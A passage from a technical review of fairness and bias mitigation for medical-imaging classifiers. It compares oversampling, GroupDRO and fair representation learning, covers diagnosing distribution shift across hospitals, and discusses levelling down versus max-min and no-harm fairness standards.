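| UK Biobank, reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.059 |
| UK Biobank, GroupDRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.028 |
| UK Biobank, oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.003 |
| London hospital, plain training | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.007 |
| London hospital, oversampling | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.012 |

On UK Biobank, oversampling almost eliminated the gap by improving results for Black people while barely lowering them for White people. Reweighting did worse than plain training, although in theory it balances the groups in the same way as oversampling. On scans from a London hospital, oversampling slightly lowered both groups' scores and widened the gap.

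The London result is weak evidence that oversampling does harm. The external set had only 84 people, and neither gap was statistically significant. Plain training had left a gap of only 0.007, so oversampling had little to remove. Neither the original unfairness nor the remedy transferred to London. This is consistent with the decomposition, because a shift can shrink a gap as well as widen it.

Lee and colleagues had better results in London by targeting what they believed was the source of the bias. Their earlier work had traced much of it to parts of the image outside the heart, so they used one network to locate the heart, cropped the scan around it, and gave the cropped image to a second network. Combined with oversampling, this raised the London scores to 0.928 for White patients and 0.920 for Black patients. The gap of 0.008 was about the same as under plain training, but both groups'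 outlines were considerably more accurate.

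## The view that the cause of the bias decides whether mitigation can help

Lee and colleagues got their best London results after tracing the bias to parts of the scan outside the heart. On a third view, researchers should likewise first find out how the bias arose and how the new patients differ, and then choose a remedy. A general comparison with ERM is the wrong test on this view, because it averages results from datasets that suit a method with results from datasets where the method could not have worked.

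Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that the data alone cannot show which remedy is right. In the hospital's training set, 25% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have pneumonia. If older people really do get pneumonia more often, age is a useful clue, and a network that cannot detect it will make slightly worse predictions. If instead the hospital X-rays older people only when they are very ill, the difference will vanish at a clinic that X-rays everyone. Age is then a misleading clue, and hiding it should help at the clinic. The 1,000 records are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which explanation is true. Every mitigation method and fairness measure relies on an assumption about what causes the difference, and Jones and Glocker want researchers to state theirs. They also leave it to experts in the field,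 such as doctors, to judge which differences between groups are legitimate.

If this view is right, a remedy that works on one dataset should also work on others with the same kind of bias. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* offers some support, since worst-group accuracy differed by less than 3% on problems that its theory treats as equivalent.

### Three sources of bias

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, use causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. A disease $D$ and the patient's group $A$ both leave traces in an image. Call the disease's traces $X_{\text{dis}}$ (the lesion in a skin photograph, for example) and the group's traces $X_{\text{grp}}$ (skin pigment). The recorded label $Y$ usually matches $D$ but can be wrong. A dataset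 is unbiased, on their definition, if the group's traces add nothing to a prediction that already uses the disease's traces:

$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{dis}}, X_{\text{grp}}) = P(Y \mid X_{\text{dis}})$$

Three simple differences between groups can stop this equation from holding. The examples in the table come from Jones and Glocker, and the last column shows how Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues created each bias in their experiments.

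| Difference between groups | What varies | Medical example | Artificial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | $P(X_{\text{dis}} \mid D, A)$ | Some places refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease looks more advanced | Blur half of one group's positive images |
| Prevalence | $P(D \mid A)$ | Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group | Delete half of one group's positive cases |
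| Annotation | $P(Y \mid D, A)$ | A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and does worse in some languages | Relabel half of one group's positive cases as negative |

In all three cases, ERM can predict more accurately by using traces of the group. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in the lungs of pneumonia patients as in healthy lungs. With the hospital's prevalences, a younger patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of pneumonia and an older one 57%. A network that cannot detect age has to give both patients the same estimate, about 52%.

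### Why hiding the group cannot help on matched data

Fair representation learning methods, including DANN, LAFTR and LNL, try to remove group information from a network's features. Researchers first developed them to achieve demographic parity, and accepted some loss of accuracy. Later researchers used them to raise each group's accuracy, sometimes on data like the training data and sometimes on data free of the training set's bias. Jones and colleagues prove that the methods cannot do this when the training and test data have the same distribution.

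Let $R_{\text{ERM}}$ be the features that plain training learns and $R_{\text{fair}}$ the features with group information removed. $I$ stands for mutual information. A successful method has to meet two conditions. It must be effective, meaning that it removes group information that ERM would have kept:

$$I(A; R_{\text{ERM}}) > I(A; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0 \quad \text{on the training data}$$

It must also be harmless, meaning that its features reveal as much about the label as the whole image does:

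$$I(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I(Y; X_{\text{dis}}, X_{\text{grp}}) \quad \text{on the test data}$$

The proof assumes that ERM keeps all the information in an image that helps predict the training labels and discards the rest. It then proceeds in four steps.

1. Features that are independent of the group can draw only on $X_{\text{dis}}$, because $X_{\text{grp}}$ depends on the group by definition.
2. ERM uses $X_{\text{grp}}$ only if it helps to predict the training labels. Removing group information is therefore effective only if the training data are biased.
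3. The information in a test image splits into two parts, $I(Y; X_{\text{dis}}) + I(Y; X_{\text{grp}} \mid X_{\text{dis}})$. Fair features can carry at most the first part, so they are harmless only if the second is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. If the two distributions are the same, the data would have to be both biased and unbiased, which is impossible.

The second step has an exception. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* points out that features that encode only the disease still contain information about the group if the disease is more common in that group. When the disease is always obvious from the image, ERM's features can therefore contain group information even though the data count as unbiased. The conclusion still holds, because features that are independent of the group cannot fully determine a diagnosis that depends on it.

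This helps to explain why LAFTR, LNL and similar methods did not beat ERM on familiar data in *MEDFAIR*. It does not explain the results for resampling or GroupDRO, which leave the group's traces in place. It is consistent with Yang and colleagues' success in closing gaps on familiar data, since a network can equalise missed cases while losing some information about the diagnosis. The proof also does not establish how large the loss is, and it may be tiny. Its assumption about ERM is more plausible for large datasets than for small ones. A network with few training cases may pick up group traces that do not help, and Jones and colleagues accept that removing them could improve the network, much as regularisation does.

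### When hiding the group might help

The contradiction disappears if the training data are biased and the test data are not. Jones and colleagues propose two hypotheses about when fair representations will beat ERM in that situation. The first is that it depends on the kind of bias in the training data, and the second is that it depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily a classifier can tell a patient's group from the image.

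Separability varies widely in medical imaging. Jones and Glocker report that networks predicted sex with an AUC of only 0.64 from eye photographs and 0.72 from one collection of skin images. Networks distinguished lighter from darker skin with an AUC of 0.89, and predicted age, race and sex from chest X-rays with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99.

Jones and colleagues tested the hypotheses on eleven pairings of a dataset with a sensitive attribute, drawn from five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye photographs. They made four versions of each training set, the original and one for each of the three kinds of bias, and always tested on unaltered data. They trained networks with ERM, LNL and CFair on every version, using five seeds, for a total of 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 networks.

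Without added bias, LNL's accuracy was about the same as ERM's or worse in both groups for all eleven pairings, which agrees with the proof. With added bias, LNL raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy only when the bias came from blurred images and the groups were easy to tell apart. It helped little when the bias came from deleted or relabelled cases. Across all three biases, LNL did significantly better relative to ERM, in the statistical sense, as separability rose. When the groups were hard to tell apart, LNL made predictions substantially worse for both groups. CFair, which matches features among patients with the same label, showed the same trends.

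A likely reason for the losses is that faint group traces overlap with the signs of disease, so the network cannot discard one without the other. There may also be less to gain in such data. By the law of total probability, a network trained on images alone learns a mixture of each group's pattern:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x)$$

If a hospital wrongly records a quarter of its sick older patients as healthy, images that indicate an 80% chance of pneumonia will be labelled as pneumonia only 60% of the time for older patients. A network that can recognise age learns to predict 60% for them. If it cannot, and four patients in five are younger, it learns to predict 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% for everyone, so the younger patients' correct labels mostly offset the errors. Jones and Glocker found this pattern when they mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases.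 Plain training lost no significant accuracy in any pairing with a separability below 0.9, and the mislabelled group's losses grew as separability rose above that. At least for wrong labels, then, adversarial training does the most harm in datasets where plain training loses the least accuracy.

These experiments show that the cause of the bias can matter, but they simplify the real problem. Jones and colleagues treated the unaltered datasets as unbiased, although collections such as CheXpert have label errors. They also used the same settings for every dataset, with adversarial training strong enough that the adversary could predict group membership no better than by guessing from group sizes. Giving the adversary less weight on individual datasets might have avoided some of the losses, because giving it no weight leaves ordinary training unchanged. They acknowledge that a proper test needs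 biased training data and unbiased test data from the real world, and that anyone who had the unbiased data could simply train on them.

### Diagnosing the shift first

To follow this advice, a hospital has to find out what has changed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed statistical tests for this. They add a variable $S$ to the causal diagram, equal to 0 at the site that supplied the training data and 1 at the new site. An arrow from $S$ to the group $A$ means that the mix of patients differs. An arrow from $S$ to the label $Y$ means that disease rates or labelling habits differ within groups, and an arrow from $S$ to the image $X$ means that images differ even among patients with the same group and label. A shift with several of these arrows is called compound.

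Missing arrows matter because they protect particular fairness measures. If the model's inputs are $V$, the diagram leads to these conditions:

| Measure | Stays the same at the new site if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | $V \perp S \mid A$ | Each group's inputs have the same distribution at both sites |
| Equalised-odds gap | $V \perp S \mid Y, A$ | Inputs have the same distribution among patients with the same group and label |
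| Error rate for given inputs | $Y \perp S \mid V$ | The same inputs carry the same risk at both sites |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed. The second condition is the group-specific prevalence shift. Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalised odds still holds under this shift.

To check for an arrow from $S$ to a variable, Schrouff and colleagues compare the variable at the two sites after making its causes match. Suppose the new hospital has more pneumonia and more older patients. They train a classifier to predict a patient's site from age alone, then use its output to weight the patients so that both sites have the same age distribution. If pneumonia is still more common at the new hospital, age cannot explain all of the difference, and they add an arrow from $S$ to $Y$. They repeat the comparison on many random resamples to obtain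 a p-value. Images have too many dimensions for this method, so they summarize them with the predictions of a model trained at the first site.

The team checked the procedure on data where they knew the answer. When they compared random samples from the same site, the tests raised false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of cases, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some younger acne patients from one sample, the tests correctly found changes in age and in acne but none in the images.

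### Two medical applications

The first application was a network that chooses among 26 skin conditions and an "other" category. The team trained it on 12,024 cases from two US states, then tested it unchanged on patients from Colombia and from clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The figures show how often the correct condition was among the network's top three guesses.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
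|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The gap between age groups was about one point in the United States, 13 points in Colombia, and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. In Colombia, the tests found all three kinds of difference from the United States: the patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and the images differed. Among women over 65 with one common type of growth, for example, the typical case had five photographs instead of three. The largest gap between skin types was similar in the two countries, at 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, though there were few patients with the darkest skin.

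The second application used records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained the model on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital. They found that patients' age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments differed between the units, but found no direct effect of the unit on test results, vital signs or length of stay. The likely common cause was the reason for admission, which the model was not given.

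The team also tested mitigation in this application. Before the adjustment, the accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit. Adjusting the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds by age in the general units cut the gap there to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the gap rose to 11.4 points and the measured violation of equalised odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16. This is probably partly because people aged 45 to 64 had been among the worse-served patients in the general units but among the better-served in the cardiac units, so a correction in their favour would have increased the imbalance in the cardiac units.

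Schrouff and colleagues also reviewed which remedies suit which shifts. For tasks like diagnosis, where the disease causes the features, their conclusions are roughly these:

| What differs at the new site | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients | Enforce equalised odds at the first site, and it will carry over |
| Only the images | Remove both group and site information, using some labelled cases from the new site |
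| Only the labels | Reweight the training data to the new disease rates and add a fairness method |
| Several of these | No method they reviewed gives a useful guarantee |

Both of Schrouff and colleagues' applications fell into the last row. The diagnosis correctly implied that a fix in the general units might fail in the cardiac ones, which was a useful warning, but it did not produce a remedy. They suggest looking beyond algorithms, for example by collecting data early from the places that will use the model.

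The tests compare averages, so they can miss other differences. They may also miss a real change if the sample from the new site is small. A finding of "no arrow" is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The results also depend on diagrams that the researchers drew themselves and describe as illustrations that would need validation before medical use.

### Two kinds of invariance and what they guarantee

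For methods that hide the group, the choice between two kinds of representation invariance matters as much as the kind of bias. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, from September 2026, connects each kind of invariance to a fairness criterion. Let $R$ be the network's features and $h(R)$ the decision, either 1 or 0, with the same threshold for everyone.

Overall invariance means that $R$ has the same distribution in every group, so $p(r \mid a) = p(r)$. The rate of positive decisions in group $a$ is then

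$$P(h(R)=1 \mid A=a) = \int h(r)\, p(r \mid a)\, dr = \int h(r)\, p(r)\, dr$$

The right-hand side does not contain $a$, so every group has the same rate. Overall invariance therefore implies demographic parity.

Label-conditional invariance means that $R$ has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label, so $p(r \mid y, a) = p(r \mid y)$. The same steps give

$$P(h(R)=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \int h(r)\, p(r \mid y)\, dr$$

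Label-conditional invariance implies equalised odds, because setting $y$ to 1 gives equal true positive rates and setting it to 0 gives equal false positive rates. Equal rates do not imply invariance, because two groups can have equal rates at one threshold even if their features differ.

When prevalence differs, a useful model cannot have both. With equal true and false positive rates in the two groups, their rates of positive decisions differ by

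$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

where $\pi_a$ is the prevalence in group $a$. This is zero only if the prevalences are equal or the model flags sick and healthy people equally often.

Overall invariance also sets a floor under the number of mistakes. Let $e_a$ be the error rate in group $a$ and $q_a$ its rate of positive decisions. False positives push $q_a$ above the true prevalence and false negatives push it below, so

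$$|q_a - \pi_a| = |P(\text{false positive} \mid a) - P(\text{false negative} \mid a)| \le e_a$$

Under demographic parity both groups have the same rate, $q$. The distance from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ cannot be longer than a route that passes through $q$, which gives

$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \le |\pi_0 - q| + |q - \pi_1| \le e_0 + e_1$$

The two error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 5 points at the hospital. Suppose the model flags exactly the 20% of younger patients who are ill. Under parity, it can then flag only 20% of older patients, although 25% are ill, so it misses one in five of the older people with pneumonia. The error rates are 0 for younger patients and 5 points for older patients, which add up to exactly the minimum.

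The two kinds of invariance also behave differently when prevalence changes. Suppose a network's only feature is whether it detects a shadow, and it detects one in 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, whatever their age. If 20% of each age group is ill, it finds a shadow in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22% of both groups, and both kinds of invariance hold. At a hospital where half the older patients are ill but still only 20% of the younger ones, it finds a shadow in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5% of older patients and 22% of younger ones. Overall invariance no longer holds, but label-conditional invariance does, because the detection rates among sick patients and among healthy ones are still the same for both age groups.

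Requiring features to match across groups among patients with the same diagnosis also has drawbacks. If older patients with pneumonia arrive with more severe disease, forcing their features to match those of younger patients hides a real difference in severity. The requirement also generally conflicts with calibrated scores when prevalence differs between groups. *DISCO* (2025) notes that a useless model can satisfy it too.

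### Results on Adult, Dutch and CheXpert

The September 2026 study tested these results on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Adult and Dutch are census datasets, used to predict high income and high-level occupation respectively. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly in CheXpert. In these four tasks, the groups were women and men. To widen the differences in prevalence, the study removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. After this, 6% of the women and 31% of the men in Adult's training data had a high income. The study enforced invariance with fair normalizing flows, networks that reshape each group's features towards a shared distribution.

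| Data | Training | AUC | AUC for guessing sex from the features | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ERM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 40 points | 28 points |
| | Overall invariance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 4 | 40 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch | ERM | 0.90 | 0.77 | 30 | 5 |
| | Overall invariance | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1 | 31 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 27 | 3 |
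| CheXpert, edema | ERM | 0.84 | 0.98 | 15 | 10 |
| | Overall invariance | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1 | 5 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 5 | 2 |
| CheXpert, cardiomegaly | ERM | 0.85 | 0.98 | 13 | 9 |
| | Overall invariance | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1 | 5 |
| | Label-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 4 | 1 |

The harm was clearest on the Dutch data, where ERM came close to equalised odds but overall invariance created a 31-point gap and cut accuracy from 82% to 64%. Overall invariance also widened an already large gap on Adult. Across 2,040 evaluations, no model's errors fell below the theoretical minimum.

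The label-conditional results for the census data are less reliable. The paper reports average equalised-odds gaps of 8 points on Adult and 3 on Dutch, but its results for individual seeds range from 41 to 48 points on Adult and from 6 to 7 on Dutch. If the seed figures are right, label-conditional invariance did not improve equalised odds on either dataset. On a third tabular dataset, about crime in US communities, even the average gap rose from 20 points to 28, though the lower-prevalence group had few positive cases.

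On CheXpert, by contrast, overall invariance roughly halved the equalised-odds gap and barely lowered AUC. As its strength setting rose from 0.05 to 0.50 and then 0.95, the gap for edema fell from 8.8 points to 1.9, then rose to 4.8, and the gap for cardiomegaly fell from 7.0 to 1.0, then rose to 5.1. At the middle setting, overall invariance did about as well on this measure as the strongest label-conditional training. Perhaps ERM relied on sex more than the difference in prevalence justified, so removing some information about sex corrected the excess and removing more overcorrected. This is consistent with the paper's advice to reduce group information to the smallest amount that accurate and fair prediction needs, rather than to zero.

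Even that made calibration for edema less equal between the sexes. The difference in their average prediction error, a measure of calibration, rose from 1.3 points under ERM to 6.2 at the middle setting and 10.1 at the highest.

### Why hiding the group could still help at new hospitals

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that DANN had the smallest average fairness gaps on external X-rays. The September 2026 study's explanation is that most popular methods do not remove group information, so their benefits come from reducing it slightly or from a general regularising effect.

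The evidence for the first half of that explanation is good. On CheXpert, a separate classifier predicted sex from DANN's features with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 for ERM in the main experiments. The result for CDANN was almost the same. Yet DANN's equalised-odds gaps were 3.3 points for edema and 3.7 for cardiomegaly, far below ERM's 10 and 9, although the two sets of runs may not have used the same patients. In a further trial of 51 configurations of various methods, a simple linear classifier could not detect group information in some features, but a more flexible one could. Any claim that a network no longer encodes race or sex therefore needs to be checked with several kinds of classifier.

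The second half is a hypothesis. The team did not establish why the methods fail, or why partial removal should narrow gaps. They also trained and tested on CheXpert alone, so they did not reproduce the setting where Yang and colleagues saw DANN's advantage. A direct test would vary the strength of removal and measure fairness at other hospitals. If the explanation is right, gaps there should shrink and then grow as removal gets stronger.

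Jones and colleagues' experiments also make Yang and colleagues' result less surprising. Chest X-rays reveal age, race and sex very clearly, and LNL sometimes beat ERM under that condition. Jones and colleagues' futility proof also does not apply when the new hospital's data differ from the training data. It is still unknown whether hiding the group can fix the kinds of differences found between Boston and the other sites. Yang and colleagues' external datasets differed in many ways at once, as did Schrouff and colleagues'.

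### No representation is fair for every later task

Some researchers have had the more ambitious goal of having a regulator or data owner clean the features once and release them, so that any model trained on them would be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this cannot work.

Their first result concerns demographic parity. If a model does not give everyone the same answer, it must be possible to find someone in one group whom it flags and someone in the other whom it does not. A population made up of people like these two would have a parity gap of 100 percentage points. So if the released features allow a model to give different people different answers, a decision based on them would be extremely unfair for some possible future population. LAFTR's guarantee is consistent with this because it covers only populations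 like the one the training data came from.

Keeping the population the same does not solve the problem for equalised odds. Suppose the hospital releases features for predicting both pneumonia and heart failure in the same patients, and at least one of these conditions is more common among older people. The features cannot both allow perfect prediction of each condition and ensure that every model using them satisfies equalised odds for both. Lechner and colleagues prove this by treating each condition as a prediction of the other.

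1. If the features allow perfect prediction of heart failure, someone could use the heart failure model to "predict" pneumonia. Because every model has to satisfy equalised odds, heart failure must be equally common in both age groups among patients with pneumonia, and also among patients without it.
2. The same argument with the conditions exchanged shows that pneumonia must be equally common in both age groups among patients with heart failure, and also among those without it.
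3. Together, these requirements fix the proportions of patients who have both conditions, only one, or neither. The proportions must be the same in both age groups.
4. Each condition is then equally common in both age groups, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The only exceptions are trivial, such as a second task whose labels are the exact reverse of the first's.

This standard of fairness is demanding because it covers even a malicious user who ignores accuracy in order to discriminate. Features may still be fair for one known task in one known population, which is what most of the methods in the benchmarks attempt. But Lechner and colleagues show that even then, the effect of removing a single feature depends on which other features the model uses. In their 12-person example, one feature is unrelated to both the group and the outcome. Adding it raises the most accurate model's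 violation of equalised odds from zero to a third with one set of other features, but lowers it from a sixth to zero with another.

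## Whether fairness means smaller gaps or a better result for the worst-off group

A hospital that has found the cause of its model's bias still has to decide what would count as an improvement. In the earlier examples, plain training produced a pneumonia model that was 94% accurate for patients under 70 and 88% accurate for older ones. We can call this model A and suppose the hospital could replace it with one of two alternatives.

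| Model | Under 70 | 70 and over | Gap | Errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain training) | 94% | 88% | 6 points | 72 |
| B | 96% | 89% | 7 points | 54 |
| C | 84% | 83% | 1 point | 162 |

Model C has by far the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy for both groups. Ranked from best to worst, the models are C, A, B by gap and B, A, C by worst-group accuracy. Researchers who report only one of these measures could therefore truthfully say that C beats ERM, if they choose the gap, or that B does, if they choose worst-group accuracy.

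Model C is an extreme case of levelling down, because narrowing the gap makes both groups worse off, not only the younger patients.

### Why flexible networks tend to level down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trace this outcome to the flexibility of deep networks. They split the error that a group $G$ can expect on new cases into three parts:

$$\text{err}_G = N_G + B_G + V_G$$

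$N_G$ is noise, the error that no model could avoid because the same image might carry different labels. $B_G$ is bias in the statistical sense, the error that remains because this kind of model cannot represent the right answer. $V_G$ is variance, the extra error that comes from learning from one particular training set. The fairness gap is then

$$|(N_0 + B_0 + V_0) - (N_1 + B_1 + V_1)|$$

Most of a simple model's error comes from noise and bias, which both already show up in the training data. Suppose a simple pneumonia model is wrong for 10% of the younger training patients and 20% of the older ones. A constraint that equalises training errors can reduce this 10-point gap by lowering accuracy somewhat for younger patients and raising it somewhat for older ones. The result should roughly carry over to new patients.

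In a deep network, the bias nearly vanishes because the network can fit almost any set of labels. The noise also drops out because most image datasets keep only one label per picture. The remaining term is the difference in variance between the two groups, $|V_0 - V_1|$. Suppose model A makes no errors on its training patients but errs on 6% of new younger patients and 12% of new older ones. Its training gap is zero even without the constraint, so its training errors can't be used to predict that older patients will fare worse.

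Yet such constraints do narrow gaps on test data. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a method can do this by making the network worse for everyone. If the hospital replaced half of model A's decisions with coin tosses, accuracy would fall from 94% to 72% for younger patients and from 88% to 69% for older ones, halving the gap. The better-served group loses more because it started further above chance. The researchers suggest that penalties may have a similar effect by adding noise to training, but did not isolate the mechanism.

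The argument depends on training errors close to zero, so it weakens when strong regularisation stops the network from fitting all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO started to work under exactly this condition. The argument also doesn't cover demographic parity, which a perfect model can violate.

### What happened on face photographs

To test the explanation, Zietlow and colleagues compared existing fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training, penalties on gaps and synthetic images, with the corresponding unmodified networks on CelebA. They treated men and women as the groups and averaged results over 13 labels. All the methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and all but one lowered true positive rates, the rates that define equal opportunity. Average accuracy would not have revealed the worse-served group's loss, because the average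 can also fall when that group improves and the better-served group loses more.

The team's own method, g-SMOTE, generates new faces by blending a photograph with similar ones that share its label. An adaptive version uses held-out data to find the worst-served group, then generates extra images of that group. The next table shows the change from plain training to the adaptive version, averaged over 32 labels.

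| Training images and groups | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000; men and women | 85.7% → 85.9% | 23.2 → 25.0 points | 89.4% → 89.6% |
| 10,000; sex and label combined | 62.2% → 64.4% | 19.4 → 13.3 points | 85.7% → 84.9% |
| 160,000; sex and label combined | 61.7% → 68.1% | 22.0 → 12.3 points | 87.4% → 85.8% |

With two groups, the worst-off group gained a quarter of a point while the gap widened by almost two points, so whether the method improved fairness depends on the measure. With four groups, both measures improved but average accuracy fell, the trade-off fairness researchers had expected. Levelling down is therefore not inevitable in deep networks, and how researchers define the groups can matter as much as which fairness measure they use.

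The two-group gain is small and was reported by the method's inventors. In another of their comparisons, ordinary augmentation with RandAugment alone raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, while adaptive g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.6%.

### The case against levelling down and the egalitarian reply

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (Russell also worked on the CelebA study) object to defining fairness as a small gap with as much accuracy preserved as possible, which they consider an oversimplified idea of equality. If a system can meet a definition of fairness only by leaving everyone worse off, materially or in how people stand towards one another, the definition is flawed. Replacing model A with model C would cause ten more errors for every 100 younger patients and five more for every 100 older ones, without helping anybody.

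They propose "levelling up" instead, which sets a minimum standard that every group must reach. A minimum of 85% accuracy would accept models A and B and reject C, but it would not decide between A and B. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up covers many possible criteria, because someone still has to choose what the minimum applies to, just as an egalitarian has to choose what to equalise. It also warns against turning the minimum back into a comparison between groups. If the rule requires the same share of each group to be above the minimum, a designer can satisfy it by lowering that share in every group.

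Some egalitarians accept levelling down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer*, an article on pandemic policy, defends restricting everyone rather than leaving the elderly to suffer alone. It argues that such a policy expresses a commitment to people's equal moral worth, which can outweigh certain gains in individual well-being. The argument is hard to extend to diagnosis because it relies on the claim that some of the interests protected by free movement are not fundamental, whereas a patient's interest in having pneumonia detected is clearly fundamental.

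Egalitarians have a better argument when treatment is scarce. Suppose that 100 younger and 100 older patients have pneumonia, and that a model flags some of them, with no false alarms. The hospital can treat only 100 patients, and chooses them at random from those flagged. If the model catches 90 of the younger patients and 60 of the older ones, 60 younger and 40 older patients get treatment on average. If a worse model catches 60 in each group, an average of 50 from each get treatment. Ten more older patients are then treated, although the worse model detects pneumonia in no more of them.

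If the hospital had enough places for everyone, the same change would leave 30 younger patients untreated and help nobody. Whether a smaller gap helps the worse-off group can therefore depend on how the hospital uses the predictions, which accuracy benchmarks do not measure.

### Chest X-rays judged by both standards

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, applied both standards to MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or "No Finding", and compared patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. Their reference point was Balanced ERM, meaning plain training with the groups resampled to equal size. They compared it with nine alternatives:

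- ordinary ERM, and a separate model for each group
- four methods that aim at equalised odds, one adversarial, two that penalise differences in score distributions, and one that imposes fairness constraints (FairALM)
- three methods that aim to help whoever does worst: GroupDRO, JTT, which retrains with more weight on the cases that a first model got wrong, and ARL, in which an adversary chooses the weights

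None of the nine methods significantly outperformed simple balancing for the worst-off group on any measure. JTT and ARL seemed to make predictions worse and less well calibrated. But balancing sometimes beat ordinary ERM, especially on AUC. Since this resampling is also a bias mitigation method, the study supports the claim that nothing beats simple balancing, but not that nothing beats ERM.

Zhang and colleagues selected each method's settings by worst-group AUC, which favoured weak penalties, and at those settings the equalised-odds methods did not seem to narrow gaps. When they varied the penalty strength for three of the methods, the gaps in true and false positive rates fell to zero at high strengths, but AUC dropped sharply and calibration worsened. No group benefited, because any rise in the true positive rate came with more false positives.

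This looks inconsistent with the later study by Yang and colleagues, who found networks with small gaps and little loss of AUC on the same Boston X-rays. The results may differ partly because they measured the gap in one kind of error, whereas these penalties aimed to equalise two. A gap in one kind of error can close without any change in AUC.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the max-min standard. Adding errors for the other groups can make a model that is best for the worst-off group equal, but turning an equal model into the best one for the worst-off group is much harder. For example, the hospital could spoil some of model B's predictions for younger patients until both groups were at 89%, but it couldn't turn model C into model B by adding errors. Max-min fairness also avoids the theorems showing that several equality criteria are incompatible, though researchers still have to choose which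 error to minimise.

The choice of metric can decide which group counts as worst off. In the "No Finding" task, models given plain training labelled Black patients healthy more often than White patients, both among the sick and among the healthy. AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. A researcher looking for the group with the lowest AUC could therefore overlook the underdiagnosis of Black patients.

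Label errors can also distort results under the max-min standard. A radiologist on the team checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for the oldest patients, and the networks also did worst on older patients. Part of that group's low score may therefore come from label errors, which no change in training method could fix.

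### The no-harm criterion and its four zones

Tan and colleagues apply the no-harm criterion in NH-Fair by sorting models into four zones, based on whether each of two groups does better or worse than under ERM. The table adds two invented models, D and E, to the hospital's choices.

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Example, compared with 94% and 88% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
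| Optimal | Gains | Gains | B: 96% and 89% | 7 points |
| Sub-optimal | Loses | Gains | D: 92% and 90% | 2 points |
| Degradation | Loses | Loses | C: 84% and 83% | 1 point |
| Unwanted | Gains | Loses | E: 96% and 87% | 9 points |

Each standard now favours a different model. C has the smallest gap, D has the best worst-group accuracy, and only B leaves no group worse off than ERM. But the no-harm criterion treats ERM's results as an entitlement, so it protects whatever advantage the better-served group has under plain training. A hospital might reasonably choose D, which lowers accuracy by two points for younger patients and raises it by two for older patients.

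A model also doesn't need a smaller gap than ERM's to be in the optimal zone, as model B shows. GapReg and RandAugment, two of the methods in NH-Fair, show how much the measures can differ as a result.

On CelebA's wavy-hair task, GapReg, which penalises gaps directly, raised the equalised-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9. This score is 100 minus the average difference between the groups' rates of correct classification among people with the same label, so the average difference fell from about 18 points to 6. Overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. The result is in the degradation zone because both groups lost accuracy, the worse-served group by 0.6 points and the better-served group by about 1.5.

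Calling this pure levelling down may be too harsh. Each group includes people with and without wavy hair, so the model could have become better at recognising one of the two while the group's overall accuracy fell. The published group accuracies don't show whether this happened. A user who cared mostly about equal error rates might also accept a loss of about a point for a 12-point improvement.

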